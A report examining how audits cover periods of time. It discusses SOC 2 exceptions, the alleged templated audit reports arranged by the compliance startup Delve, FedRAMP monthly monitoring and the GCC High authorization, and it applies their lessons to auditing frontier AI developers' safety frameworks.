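The list of tests includes some controls that the auditor was unable to test. Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, gives the examples of a data breach procedure at a company that had no breach and a termination procedure at a company that dismissed nobody. The auditor had nothing to sample in these cases, so they don't count as failures or hurt the auditor's conclusion.

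Missing evidence may produce a similar-looking entry, but it is a different problem. In another of ISAE 3402's model opinions, a computer error has deleted the records of the loan-payment check for part of the period. The check should have run, but the auditor can't tell whether it did, and so qualifies the opinion. A reader who sees that the auditor could not test a control should therefore find out whether the triggering event never happened or the evidence was unavailable.

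Even a claim that nothing happened needs support. Strike Graph offers its customers a template for an "attestation of non-occurrence", in which the customer declares that the event did not occur. An auditor can use payroll records to check a claim that no employees left, but a claim that nobody broke in is harder to check, because a company that is bad at detecting intruders will record fewer break-ins. This is why the AUASB, as described earlier, only accepts a control that was never triggered if there is good evidence that the organization was watching for the trigger.

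Several of the most important controls in a safety framework may never operate during an audit period. A developer may promise to pause training if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, or to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. If the developer's evaluations are too weak to detect this, the control will not operate and the auditor will have nothing to test. The auditor therefore needs to examine the evaluations too, for instance by confirming that the developer ran them on every model and used methods that could detect the relevant ability. A drill can test whether staff know the procedure, but not whether executives would follow it when a pause would delay a major release.

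### What readers can do, and what they seem to do

A careful reader first considers how each exception affects their own use of the service. A hospital that sends patient notes to an AI developer should care a great deal about a missed review of the system that holds those notes, but it has little direct interest in a missed review of the system that stores the model weights.

The hospital can then ask for proof of the repair, such as the completed review, a list of the permissions the manager removed, and the access logs for the months in between. The accounting firm Deloitte suggests that readers also ask whether the company checked what the failure had exposed, and whether the auditor tested the repair. If the answers are poor, the hospital can add a control of its own, such as removing patients' names before it sends the notes. It can also change the contract, such as by requiring notice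 of any further missed review within ten days or allowing the hospital to leave without penalty if the failure recurs.

Readers can also check last year's report, since an exception that appears in both years suggests that management's first response did not work. KPMG found that companies often failed to fix exceptions, which then reappeared in later years. It also observes that Type II reports typically have fewer exceptions from the second year onward, so perhaps companies fix the easy problems and leave the others. KPMG urges companies to update customers on repairs as they progress, rather than make them wait 12 months for the next report. Customers can wait even longer to learn of the original failure. The auditor signed ANS's 2025 report, for example, more than 14 months after the audited period began.

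Little evidence shows how many readers do any of this, and much of it comes from people who sell related services. KPMG reports a marked increase in scrutiny from customers' auditors when a report contains exceptions, particularly exceptions about access or changes to systems. It gives a firsthand account of only one case, in which a client considered an access exception low-risk but then got repeated requests about it from customers and their auditors and had to investigate further.

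Others believe that most buyers barely look at the reports. Chio (2026), who runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, thinks in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that buyers demand the report, feel reassured when it arrives and move on. Lazzarotti (2026) similarly thinks in *The Delve Scandal*, an article from a law firm, that organizations may accept reports without examining their scope or method. Neither gives figures.

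These accounts may describe different readers. An accountant who relies on a report to audit a customer's books has to evaluate it, while a purchasing department may only need to have one on file. Lazzarotti argues that some buyers, those who manage US employee benefit plans, may breach their legal duty of prudence if they collect a SOC 2 report without evaluating it.

### Whether exceptions should count against a company

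One view is that a few exceptions are a good sign, because they show that the auditor did some real testing. Lazzarotti thinks "zero incidents" across dozens of organizations should make readers curious. He was responding to allegations that the compliance startup Delve had produced fraudulent reports with nearly identical findings for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes the allegations.

A rough calculation partly supports this view. Suppose 2% of auditors do no real testing and never report an exception, while the honest ones find no exceptions in 2% of their Type II reports, as KPMG did. If all auditors issue the same number of reports, about half of the reports without exceptions would come from auditors who tested nothing.

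But KPMG's 2% probably doesn't apply to small companies, which have fewer controls that can fail. If each control independently has a 2% chance of producing an exception, a report on 140 controls has about a 6% chance of containing none, and a report on 40 has about a 45% chance. If 45% of honest auditors' reports had no exceptions, only about 4% of the reports without exceptions would come from auditors who tested nothing. A report without exceptions is grounds for suspicion when the company is large and complicated, but a small startup's controls may all have worked that year.

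On the opposing view, buyers punish exceptions, so companies try to avoid them. Chio describes large contracts that depend on a SOC 2 report and sales teams that race to get one. Even if an exception doesn't lose the company a sale, it can lead to weeks of questions, as it did for KPMG's client. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so it has a reason to prefer one who finds few exceptions.

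A company can also avoid exceptions by promising less. The website SOC2Auditors describes a company that requires new staff to complete security training within 30 days. One employee finishes on day 35, and the auditor records an exception. If the company changes the limit to 60 days, finishing on day 35 is no longer an exception, but nobody gets trained sooner. The SOC 2 criteria limit how far a company can loosen its promises, but a safety framework has no such limit. If customers and journalists treated every exception as a scandal, a frontier developer could respond by replacing its precise promises with vague ones.

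I think both views are right, because one concerns what exceptions reveal about an audit and the other concerns how companies react to being judged by them.

If readers object to failures that a company can't explain or hasn't fixed, rather than to the number of exceptions, they can benefit from reported exceptions without encouraging companies to make weaker promises.

### An invented exception table for a safety framework

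The table below lists an auditor's findings in an invented example. The developer released eight models in 2027, and the report was published in mid-February 2028.

| Control | Test and result | Cause and response |
|---|---|---|
| A named officer reads the dangerous-capability results and signs before each release | Inspected all 8 releases. For 1, in March, the officer signed three days after the release | Staff had classed the model as a minor update. The developer has since added an automatic block, which the auditor has not tested |
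| A manager reviews access to the model weights every quarter | Inspected all 8 reviews of the two stores. 1 was missing | Two contractors kept access for five months after their work ended. According to the developer, logs show no use |
| Engineers retest the misuse classifier after every change | Inspected 25 of 140 changes. 2 had no test results | Both were urgent weekend fixes. The developer has since retested the classifier |
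| The developer adds safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold | Could not test, because no evaluation recorded a crossing | The developer's own staff ran all the evaluations |

The developer's directors could act on every row, and could do so during the year if the auditor reported each failure on finding it. They could, for example, delay the next release until the auditor had tested the automatic block. A business customer could ask for the classifier results or limit what its staff do with the model, but it has little influence over the exception in the fourth row, where the main danger is to other people. A regulator with the necessary powers could demand the access logs and have outsiders repeat the evaluations. Under the usual SOC 2 restrictions, members of the public would not ordinarily see the table.

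Even readers who did see it would not learn of the late signature until 11 months after the release. ISAE 3402 partly provides a faster route. If an auditor discovers fraud, a breach of the law or an uncorrected error that may affect customers, the auditor must find out whether the company has told those customers. If it hasn't and won't, the auditor must act, which can include informing a regulator where the law requires it. An agreement to audit a safety framework could similarly require the auditor to notify the regulator within days when a release lacks a signature, and leave the full explanation for the annual report.

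## The Delve case: 259 Type II reports with the same findings

A list of exceptions is useful only if somebody carried out the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers accused Delve, a US startup that sells compliance software, of arranging SOC 2 reports for hundreds of companies with auditors' findings copied from a template. Delve denies this. The group could compare hundreds of the reports side by side, which readers of SOC 2 reports can almost never do.

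Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and offered to get customers through SOC 2 in days rather than months. Chio's article in Corporate Compliance Insights puts Delve's funding at $32 million and its valuation at $300 million.

### What the customers found

In late December 2025, someone emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports was open to anyone online. An employee of one customer, who wrote *Delve* (2026) under the name DeepDelver, compared notes with people at several others. The group obtained the drafts and searched the text of 575 files. These included 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II.

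The same clumsy sentence, about an "Endpoint Security Solution" that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. The exception was a subsidiary of a listed company that had written its own system description. The repetition alone doesn't show that the audits were faulty, because the sentence belongs to the system description, which is management's responsibility. A customer that adopts a template without reading it may describe software it doesn't have, even if its auditor tested the controls properly.

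The Type II reports are stronger evidence because the repeated text is in the auditor's part. According to DeepDelver, all 259 reports contained identical tests and results, and all listed the same four controls as ones the auditor could not test.

| Control | Reason given in all 259 reports |
|---|---|
| Staff document security incidents and the lessons from them | No security incidents |
| The company tells staff about significant changes to key people and roles | No significant changes |
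| The company holds cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents |
| The company deletes a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customers left |

An entry like this is ordinary in a single report. The insurance entry is odd even in one report, because an auditor can read an insurance policy without waiting for an incident.

The 259 entries can all be true only if every company got through its audit period without the events in the table. If each company has a chance q of avoiding a certain event during that period, the chance that all 259 do so is q^259. DeepDelver gives the usual period as three months. If only one company in a hundred loses a customer in that time (q = 99%), the chance that none of the 259 does is about 7%. The table involves three kinds of event (incidents, staff changes and customer departures), and if q is 99% for each, the chance that none of them happens at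 any of the companies is about 0.04%. If q is 90% for customer departures, the chance that no company loses a customer is about one in 700 billion.

The calculation assumes that the companies are independent. Fewer staff changes would also count under a narrow reading of "significant". DeepDelver concedes that perhaps none of these companies had a breach, but it is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer.

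DeepDelver found that in some drafts the auditor's opinion, tests and results were already complete. The customer had not yet filled in the parts Delve had highlighted for it to supply: a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organization chart.

The explanation may be partly innocent, since the opinion is mostly standard wording that an auditor could draft early and change if the evidence required. But "no customers left" is a fact about one company in one period, and somebody has to look it up.

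A lot therefore depends on whether the auditors changed the drafts before signing. DeepDelver compared the drafts with the final reports for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, and found that the only difference was a digital signature from the audit firm Accorp. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other reports but gives only these two examples. An investigator with all the signed reports could settle the question quickly by comparing them with the drafts.

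### Delve's answer

Delve's main defense is that it is not the auditor. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said in a blog post quoted by Infinity Compliance. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes Delve's position that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that what DeepDelver calls pre-filled evidence is a set of standard templates.

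In early April, Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots. Kaushik also apologized to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik announced that Delve would remove audit firms that did not meet its standards, offer free repeat audits, and halt any automation that touched audit work.

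Much of this is compatible with the allegation. DeepDelver claims that Delve wrote what the auditors signed, which could be true even if Delve never signed anything. Kaushik calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so both sides agree on where it came from. If somebody stole it, that may be a crime, but the theft would not explain why the reports match. In his April statement, Kaushik defends the use of templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments but does not mention the four identical test results.

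The changes don't settle the matter either. A company might offer free repeat audits because it knows the first ones were bad, or to keep frightened customers from leaving.

### The audit firms, the investor and the profession

DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the preceding six months went through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both approved whatever Delve gave them. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate. DeepDelver also names Accorian, because one draft had Accorian's cover but Accorp's license number, and Glocert, which Delve reportedly turned to for ISO 27001 after the leak. However, DeepDelver assumes that Delve misled a fifth firm, Prescient, whose report on the software company Lovable contained tests and conclusions that seemed specific to Lovable.

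The startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its program. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, links Delve to Mercor, which supplies data to several AI developers and suffered a breach. The plaintiffs in a class action filed against Mercor in California on 1 April 2026 allege that it lacked basic cybersecurity protections. Even if they are right, it would not follow that a bad audit caused the breach.

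Neither an investor's decision nor a complaint against a customer is a finding that Delve's reports were fraudulent. A court could make that finding, and a state board of accountancy, which licenses accountants, could discipline an audit firm.

The AICPA has acted on the general problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the AICPA issued in May 2026 to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. A firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to each client. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or have an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to begin contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms in June, early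 in the review process.

The profession knew of the problem before DeepDelver published. In February 2026, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described firms whose reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo", in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Schellman competes with such firms, so O'Brien has an interest in the complaint, but anyone with several of a firm's reports could check it by comparing them. In the same article, Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum argued that firms that don't follow the standards should be reported to their state board.

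### How every check could fail at once

If DeepDelver is right, Delve did both the company's job and the auditor's by supplying the policies, the minutes of board meetings that never took place, the auditor and the auditor's conclusions. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the scheme would still need a licensed accounting firm willing to sign.

An audit firm that gets most of its clients from one software company has a strong reason to accommodate that company. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an ethics article, lists the warning signs: referrals concentrated in one vendor, deadlines set by the vendor, and a package in which the vendor sells the audit and sets the fee. The auditor is supposed to set the fee. An auditor who can't reduce such threats to an acceptable level should decline the work.

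The prices in DeepDelver's account suggest that the audits may have involved little work. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, a Gradient director offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours on both audits combined.

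The customer had little reason to object, since it had chosen the supplier that promised a clean report with the least effort. DeepDelver admits that the group's companies adopted policies they knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave buyers false answers about security.

Most buyers could not tell that the reports shared the same findings, because each received only one confidential report, and a single copy of a template looks like a normal report. DeepDelver says some buyers never opened theirs, but others asked for the penetration test report or the latest risk assessment, and several sales fell through because the company had nothing honest to send. Those buyers found the problem by asking one question each and did not need to see anyone else's report.

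Peer review was too infrequent and too narrow. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), a firm is reviewed once every three years. If the firm does SOC 2 work, the reviewer must sample some of it, but the review gives no assurance about any individual engagement. The May alert acknowledges that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Outsiders can see the results. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer review records on behalf of the software vendor Secureframe and identified 261 firms that audit SOC 2. A buyer can look up the firm that signed a report, but a passing result may be nearly three years old.

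### Where the period matters

An auditor who isn't independent can make any kind of report unreliable, including one about a single day. But two of DeepDelver's claims are specifically about period-of-time assurance.

The first is that Delve collected evidence once and presented it as covering the whole period. Employees secured their laptops by hand and uploaded screenshots of the settings, which showed neither a username nor a device number. A screenshot from the right day might be enough for a Type I report but not for a Type II report, since an employee could have switched the protection off an hour later. Yet the reports stated that the auditor had observed daily scans of workstations and found no exceptions. A company with 20 laptops should have about 1,800 scan results for a 90-day period. Under the process DeepDelver describes, it would have had one set of screenshots for each laptop.

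DeepDelver also says that Delve marked checks as passed for employees whom the company had forgotten to enroll before the period began. Kaushik replies that the critics ignore more than 600 automated tests, but DeepDelver counts only 14 integrations that connect to anything, most with one or two tests. Checking the logs could resolve this, since a test that runs every day leaves a dated record each time.

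The other claim concerns the finding that nothing happened. Only Type II auditors need this finding. It requires no sample, so an auditor who wanted to avoid work could use it for the controls that matter most in an emergency.

### What would have caught it

Comparing reports would have been the quickest way to detect the problem. The May alert suggests that a reviewer who suspects a problem should pull several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If every report comes from one template, comparing any two will reveal it. If half do, five reports chosen at random will include at least two of them about 81% of the time. If a fifth do, the figure falls to 26%, so a firm that mixes real audits with fake ones has a good chance of escaping detection.

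Text searches will also become less useful, because a language model can word the same empty finding in 259 different ways. Reviewers would have to compare the findings themselves, such as which controls auditors could not test and how large the samples were. They would still have few reports on frontier developers to compare, because few companies have a safety framework and each might hire a different auditor.

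Checking raw evidence doesn't require a large number of reports. Billing records show whether a customer left, payroll shows whether a senior employee did, and device logs show whether the scans ran. The auditor has to take these from the original systems rather than from the software that prepared the client for the audit. Good compliance tools connect to those systems directly, which is a legitimate way to shorten an audit. A frontier developer with a release every few weeks will want fast audits too, and its auditor could pull evaluation results and release times from the developer's systems instead of accepting a summary.

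Somebody also has to inspect the auditor's own files. An inspector who found that the results were older than the evidence would not need statistics to detect a problem. Whether peer reviewers or one of the oversight bodies proposed for AI auditors do the inspections, they have to be frequent enough to keep up with model releases. A developer that released a model every two months would release 18 in the three years between peer reviews of its auditor.

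## FedRAMP: monthly monitoring of cloud services used by the US government

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), US government agencies can get some new evidence from their cloud providers every month, while SOC 2 customers usually wait a year. The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same service. The *Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (FedRAMP, 2018) traces the monthly checks to a 2010 memorandum in which the White House budget office replaced one-off security approvals with assessment throughout a system's life.

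FedRAMP is moving providers to a redesigned program, FedRAMP 20x, which uses automated evidence and has new rules on changes to cloud services. But FedRAMP expects approvals under the traditional rules to stay active until at least the end of 2028.

### Who does what

FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) sets out each party's role. The provider runs the service and is responsible for its security controls. An independent assessor, usually a firm that FedRAMP recognizes, tests the controls before approval and once a year afterwards. At each agency, an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, grants an authority to operate. The FedRAMP program office, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), writes the guidance, lists approved services on a public website and makes the monitoring files available to agencies.

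An agency can reuse the evidence that another agency has accepted, but it must decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable and do its own monitoring. As with SOC 2, the company being assessed hires and pays the assessor, which ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, describes as a potential conflict of interest.

### What the provider does each month

At least once a month, the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases with a program that looks for known flaws, such as a software version with a published security hole. The scan normally has to cover every machine. With an agency's approval, the provider can instead scan a random sample of machines built from the same template, since 1,000 identical servers should have the same flaws. A full scan avoids the uncertainty of SOC 2 sampling, but it misses the kinds of flaw that the program can't detect.

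The provider also updates its inventory, because the scan may miss unlisted machines. It records open weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", along with how and when it will repair each one. Every month it uploads the inventory and the plan to a secure repository. Agencies get the raw scan files only if their agreements with the provider require them.

Under the IIA's definitions, this is monitoring rather than auditing, because the provider checks itself. FedRAMP requires machine-readable evidence that the scanner's settings still match those the assessor checked, which makes it harder for a provider to switch off an inconvenient test. But the assessor ordinarily returns only for the annual assessment or a significant change.

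According to the security vendor Cogent, providers have 30 days to repair high-severity weaknesses, 90 for moderate and 180 for low, counted from detection. FedRAMP's own documents support these numbers. In the playbook, high and moderate weaknesses count as late at 30 and 90 days, and FedRAMP's *POA&M Template Completion Guide* gives 180 days for low-severity findings from automated tools. A provider can also ask an agency to accept a finding as a false alarm, lower its severity, or allow it to remain because the service needs it.

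At the annual assessment, the assessor tests a core set of controls that FedRAMP selects, any controls affected by system changes, and any not assessed within three years. The assessor also checks that weaknesses the provider marked as closed are closed. A control outside the core set could therefore go up to three years without an independent test, which the AUASB's rules would not allow for an important control.

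### One severe weakness from scan to closure

The dates below are invented but follow the playbook's schedule, including its advice to upload the files a week before a monthly meeting with agencies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The monthly scan finds no severe weaknesses |
| 5 February | An engineer installs software with a known high-severity flaw |
| 3 March | The next scan finds the flaw, and the 30 days begin |
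| 10 March | The provider uploads its monthly files |
| 17 March | The provider and its agency customers meet |
| 2 April | The deadline passes. The provider has a patch, but it breaks another feature |
| 10 April | The new files show the repair as late |
| 20 April | The provider installs a working patch |
| 3 May | The scan no longer finds the flaw |
| 10 May | The provider marks the weakness as closed |
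| 14 September | The assessor confirms the closure during the annual assessment |

The flaw was in the system for 74 days, but only 48 counted towards the provider's deadline because the count started at detection. An agency could have learned of the flaw on 10 March if it received the scan files, but might have had to wait until 10 April if it received only the list. The playbook tells providers to track each weakness as a separate item, but the older completion guide lets them leave scanner findings off the list until those findings are overdue.

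Even so, monthly reporting is much faster than annual reporting. With a one-month period and a one-week reporting lag, the earlier formula gives a longest wait of about five weeks and an average of about three. An AI developer that sent out release records on this schedule would report on most models before releasing the next one. But the records would come from the developer itself, and in the example no independent party checks the repair until almost five months after the provider makes it.

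Monthly scanning is also becoming too slow for the government. In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered agencies to prioritize repairs by factors such as whether a flaw is exposed to the public and whether attackers already use it. FedRAMP (2026) responded that the monthly process most providers follow is "insufficient". It made new rules for finding and repairing flaws mandatory from 7 December 2026, and it plans to revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow them after 7 March 2027.

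### From a request for an explanation to revocation

If a provider falls behind, the agency can first request a detailed finding review, in which the provider explains the cause and the remedy. The next step is a corrective action plan, for which the provider has to analyze the root cause and commit to dates. If that fails, the agency can suspend the provider's authorization, and finally revoke it and move its own data elsewhere. An agency can skip steps when the problem is severe.

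The playbook suggests triggers for the first two steps.

| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Five or more high-severity weaknesses open for over 30 days | Detailed finding review |
| Five or more high-severity weaknesses open for over 60 days | Corrective action plan |
| Ten or more moderate weaknesses open for over 90 days | Detailed finding review |
| Ten or more moderate weaknesses open for over 120 days | Corrective action plan |
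| Annual assessment package delivered late | Corrective action plan |
| Known problems not reported, or scans manipulated | Corrective action plan |

Agencies can choose which triggers to adopt. The thresholds for late repairs are based on the number of weaknesses, regardless of how dangerous each one is within its severity level, so the flaw in the example would not have set off any of them. A provider could leave four severe weaknesses open for a year without reaching the threshold. An agency could still act on its own judgment, but only if someone there noticed the problem in the files.

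Manipulation is harder to notice. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department indicted a former employee of the consulting company Accenture. Prosecutors allege that she hid deficiencies in a cloud platform from its assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government.

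### Who reads the files

Authorizing officials typically leave the monthly review to security officers on their agency's staff. When a service has more than one agency customer, the provider must organize a joint process. FedRAMP recommends a one-hour monthly meeting for this. In some groups, a few agencies volunteer to make decisions for the rest. In others, a request counts as approved if nobody objects within an agreed time, such as two weeks, so a provider could get a weakness downgraded without anyone having read the request.

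Agencies have a lot of monitoring material to read. *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the 24 largest agencies used a median of 56 FedRAMP services. If a security officer spent four hours a month on each service, which is a guess, 56 services would take 224 hours, more than one person's full-time work. Even a quick look at every service would take up much of somebody's job. According to ProPublica, agencies often lack the staff and resources for thorough reviews.

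The program office doesn't make up for this. FedRAMP acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to actively monitor all the services under the traditional rules. It checks that each annual assessment package is complete and that the latest assessment recommends keeping the authorization.

Some services used to be monitored more centrally. A Joint Authorization Board, made up of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, approved them on behalf of the whole government. When the board ended, FedRAMP (2024) planned to hand the monitoring of each service to one of the three agencies. *FedRAMP Announces New Approach to Assessing Security of Cloud Services Providers*, a note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the program office would stop central monitoring of these services after 31 March 2025. Agosta, a FedRAMP official, told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the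 program would "not have the manpower" to continue.

ProPublica reports that the program has about two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. In early 2026, FedRAMP tested the emergency inboxes of services that included 446 rated moderate-impact. The staff are working on new authorizations, but even if they all did nothing except read the monthly files for those 446 services, each person would have about 220 sets a year, or nearly one every working day.

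Providers have also missed messages from the government. FedRAMP (2026) says its messages about an emergency directive from CISA "systematically failed to reach" providers because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% of providers answered the inbox test, and 93% of those met the deadline. About a quarter of all providers therefore answered late or not at all.

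### Whether agencies reviewed what they received

Auditors have repeatedly found gaps in the monitoring. In 2019, GAO concluded that the program's process for monitoring security controls was limited and its guidance was not always clear. In 2023, GAO found that the Department of Agriculture had only partly implemented continuous monitoring for each of the three systems GAO examined. The department then said it would review the providers' reports monthly, and GAO has since closed at least one of the resulting recommendations as implemented.

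GAO's 2026 audit covered two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems, but that measure also covers work such as keeping the agency's own logs and running its scanning tools. GAO found evidence that someone had reviewed the provider's files for six of the eight systems. It found no such evidence for one system at the State Department and one at the Small Business Administration. State's officials said that they did not hold monthly monitoring meetings with that system's provider and that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization.

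An agency may have done the work even when GAO has no evidence of it. The Department of Transportation disputed a draft finding about its scanning tools, and GAO withdrew the finding after the department supplied more documents. GAO also chose too few agencies to estimate a rate for the whole government.

Inspectors general, who audit their own agencies, have found similar problems. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) reviewed 35 audits of cloud security from 2014 to 2024, and ten had findings on continuous monitoring. CIGIE's *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026) describes a 2022 audit that found the Labor Department did not always complete its reviews of providers on schedule. Another audit from that year found that the Internal Revenue Service was not doing the required reviews for one cloud platform.

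A 2023 audit of the Defense Department found that its authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents for three commercial services because they thought the existing FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations were enough. FedRAMP let agencies share the work of assessment, but these officials treated the shared approval as a substitute for their own review. Customers who file a SOC 2 report without reading it make much the same mistake.

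### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. According to ProPublica, they stole data and emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported in 2024 that the hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that let users into their email. Microsoft could not establish how they got the key. The board judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The State Department discovered the theft through an alert its own staff had set up on its email logs.

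Monthly scans could hardly have detected this, because a stolen key is not a software flaw and the forged tokens looked valid. Reading the monthly files more carefully would probably not have helped either. An assessor might have noticed the danger by asking the age of every key the email service accepted. But the key belonged to Microsoft's consumer account system, which an assessor of the government service might have had no reason to examine.

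The Government Accountability Office (GAO) treats an agency's review of its logs as part of continuous monitoring. In 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs could not show GAO that it reviewed the logs for either of the two systems GAO examined. AI developers may have a similar gap. Regular checks on known controls can miss a new kind of failure that would show up in records of how people use a model, if someone reviews those records.

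### The authorization of GCC High

Microsoft's GCC High is a set of cloud services for more sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and began using it, and FedRAMP's review started that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. They planned to start with the email service, Exchange Online, and then continue to the others, but a former reviewer told ProPublica that they "never got past Exchange".

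The same reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms Microsoft had hired, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get complete information either. FedRAMP encouraged such private reports because assessors might not want to criticize a paying client openly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. GSA says an assessor should state such problems in a formal finding so the provider can fix them.

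In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start over. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department supported the company. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. That team finished reviewing only two of the many services but found fundamental problems, including problems with vulnerability scanning and timely repairs. It reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security.

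FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. According to an internal summary, refusing would affect agencies already using the product, and authorizing it with conditions for further oversight was the better option. FedRAMP attached a report describing the deficiencies and instructing agencies to review the package carefully.

*Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a post by a Microsoft vice president, calls this reporting flawed and says the authorization followed an exhaustive technical review, with a plan for the remaining items. It also says that GCC High is continuously monitored and annually audited. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and had since met the conditions of the authorization. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed the dispute over the diagrams on the lack of any standard for drawing them. This is the problem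 of unsuitable criteria again, although the reviewers say they gave Microsoft a template and that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail.

GSA, which responded on FedRAMP's behalf, did not answer questions specifically about GCC High. It said the program has made significant reforms since 2020 and that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. By that standard, FedRAMP did its job when it attached the warning. But many agencies lack the staff to act on such a warning, and the audits show that some officials treat an authorization as permission to skip the review.

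The reviewers saw the problem and reported it, but the people in charge decided to go ahead. They had some reasons, since the Justice Department considered the product better than the government's old data centers, and ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into GCC High. The larger mistake was letting agencies deploy the product during a review that lasted almost five years, because by the end a refusal would have been very disruptive. An auditor of a frontier developer could face the same pressure if thousands of businesses already rely on a model when the auditor finds that the developer can't show its safeguards work.

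ProPublica also found a problem that the monthly files were unlikely to reveal. Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department restricts such work to US citizens unless it grants a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges the written security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. But a Justice employee told ProPublica that officials there learned of the arrangement from its reporting. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

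## FedRAMP 20x: automated evidence and rules for significant changes

Under the traditional FedRAMP rules, a cloud provider needed an agency's approval before making a major change to its service. Of the rules covered so far, this one is the most similar to a rule for model releases, but FedRAMP is now replacing it. In the redesigned program, FedRAMP 20x, providers classify their own changes and notify their customers. Automated checks also replace much of the written description.

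### Why the government redesigned the program

FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that in late 2024, final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to finish 50 in the coming year.

Approved services were also slow to change, because a few overburdened agency teams had to review their changes. FedRAMP quotes the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which said a change request took 4 to 12 months. Many providers built separate versions for the government, which FedRAMP considers worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

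In July 2024, the White House budget office told FedRAMP to let providers make changes without advance approval of each one. The General Services Administration announced 20x in March 2025. It initially planned to replace the annual assessments with "simple automated checks", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP 20x Initiative Promises Major Changes for Federal Cloud Service Providers* (2025). The final rules kept the annual assessments.

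FedRAMP ran two pilots first. It initially authorized 12 of 26 applicants at the low-impact level and 8 of 14 at the moderate level, and expected to approve more from both groups. It published final rules in June 2026 and, according to the assessment firm Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026), began taking applications for the main certification classes on 31 August. That was five months later than planned.

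The new classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new entry level. By 3 November, seven products had a full Class A certification and one, from the AI search company Perplexity, had a full Class C (Will 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Another 12 had pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products were in the process, and Anthropic was among the applicants.

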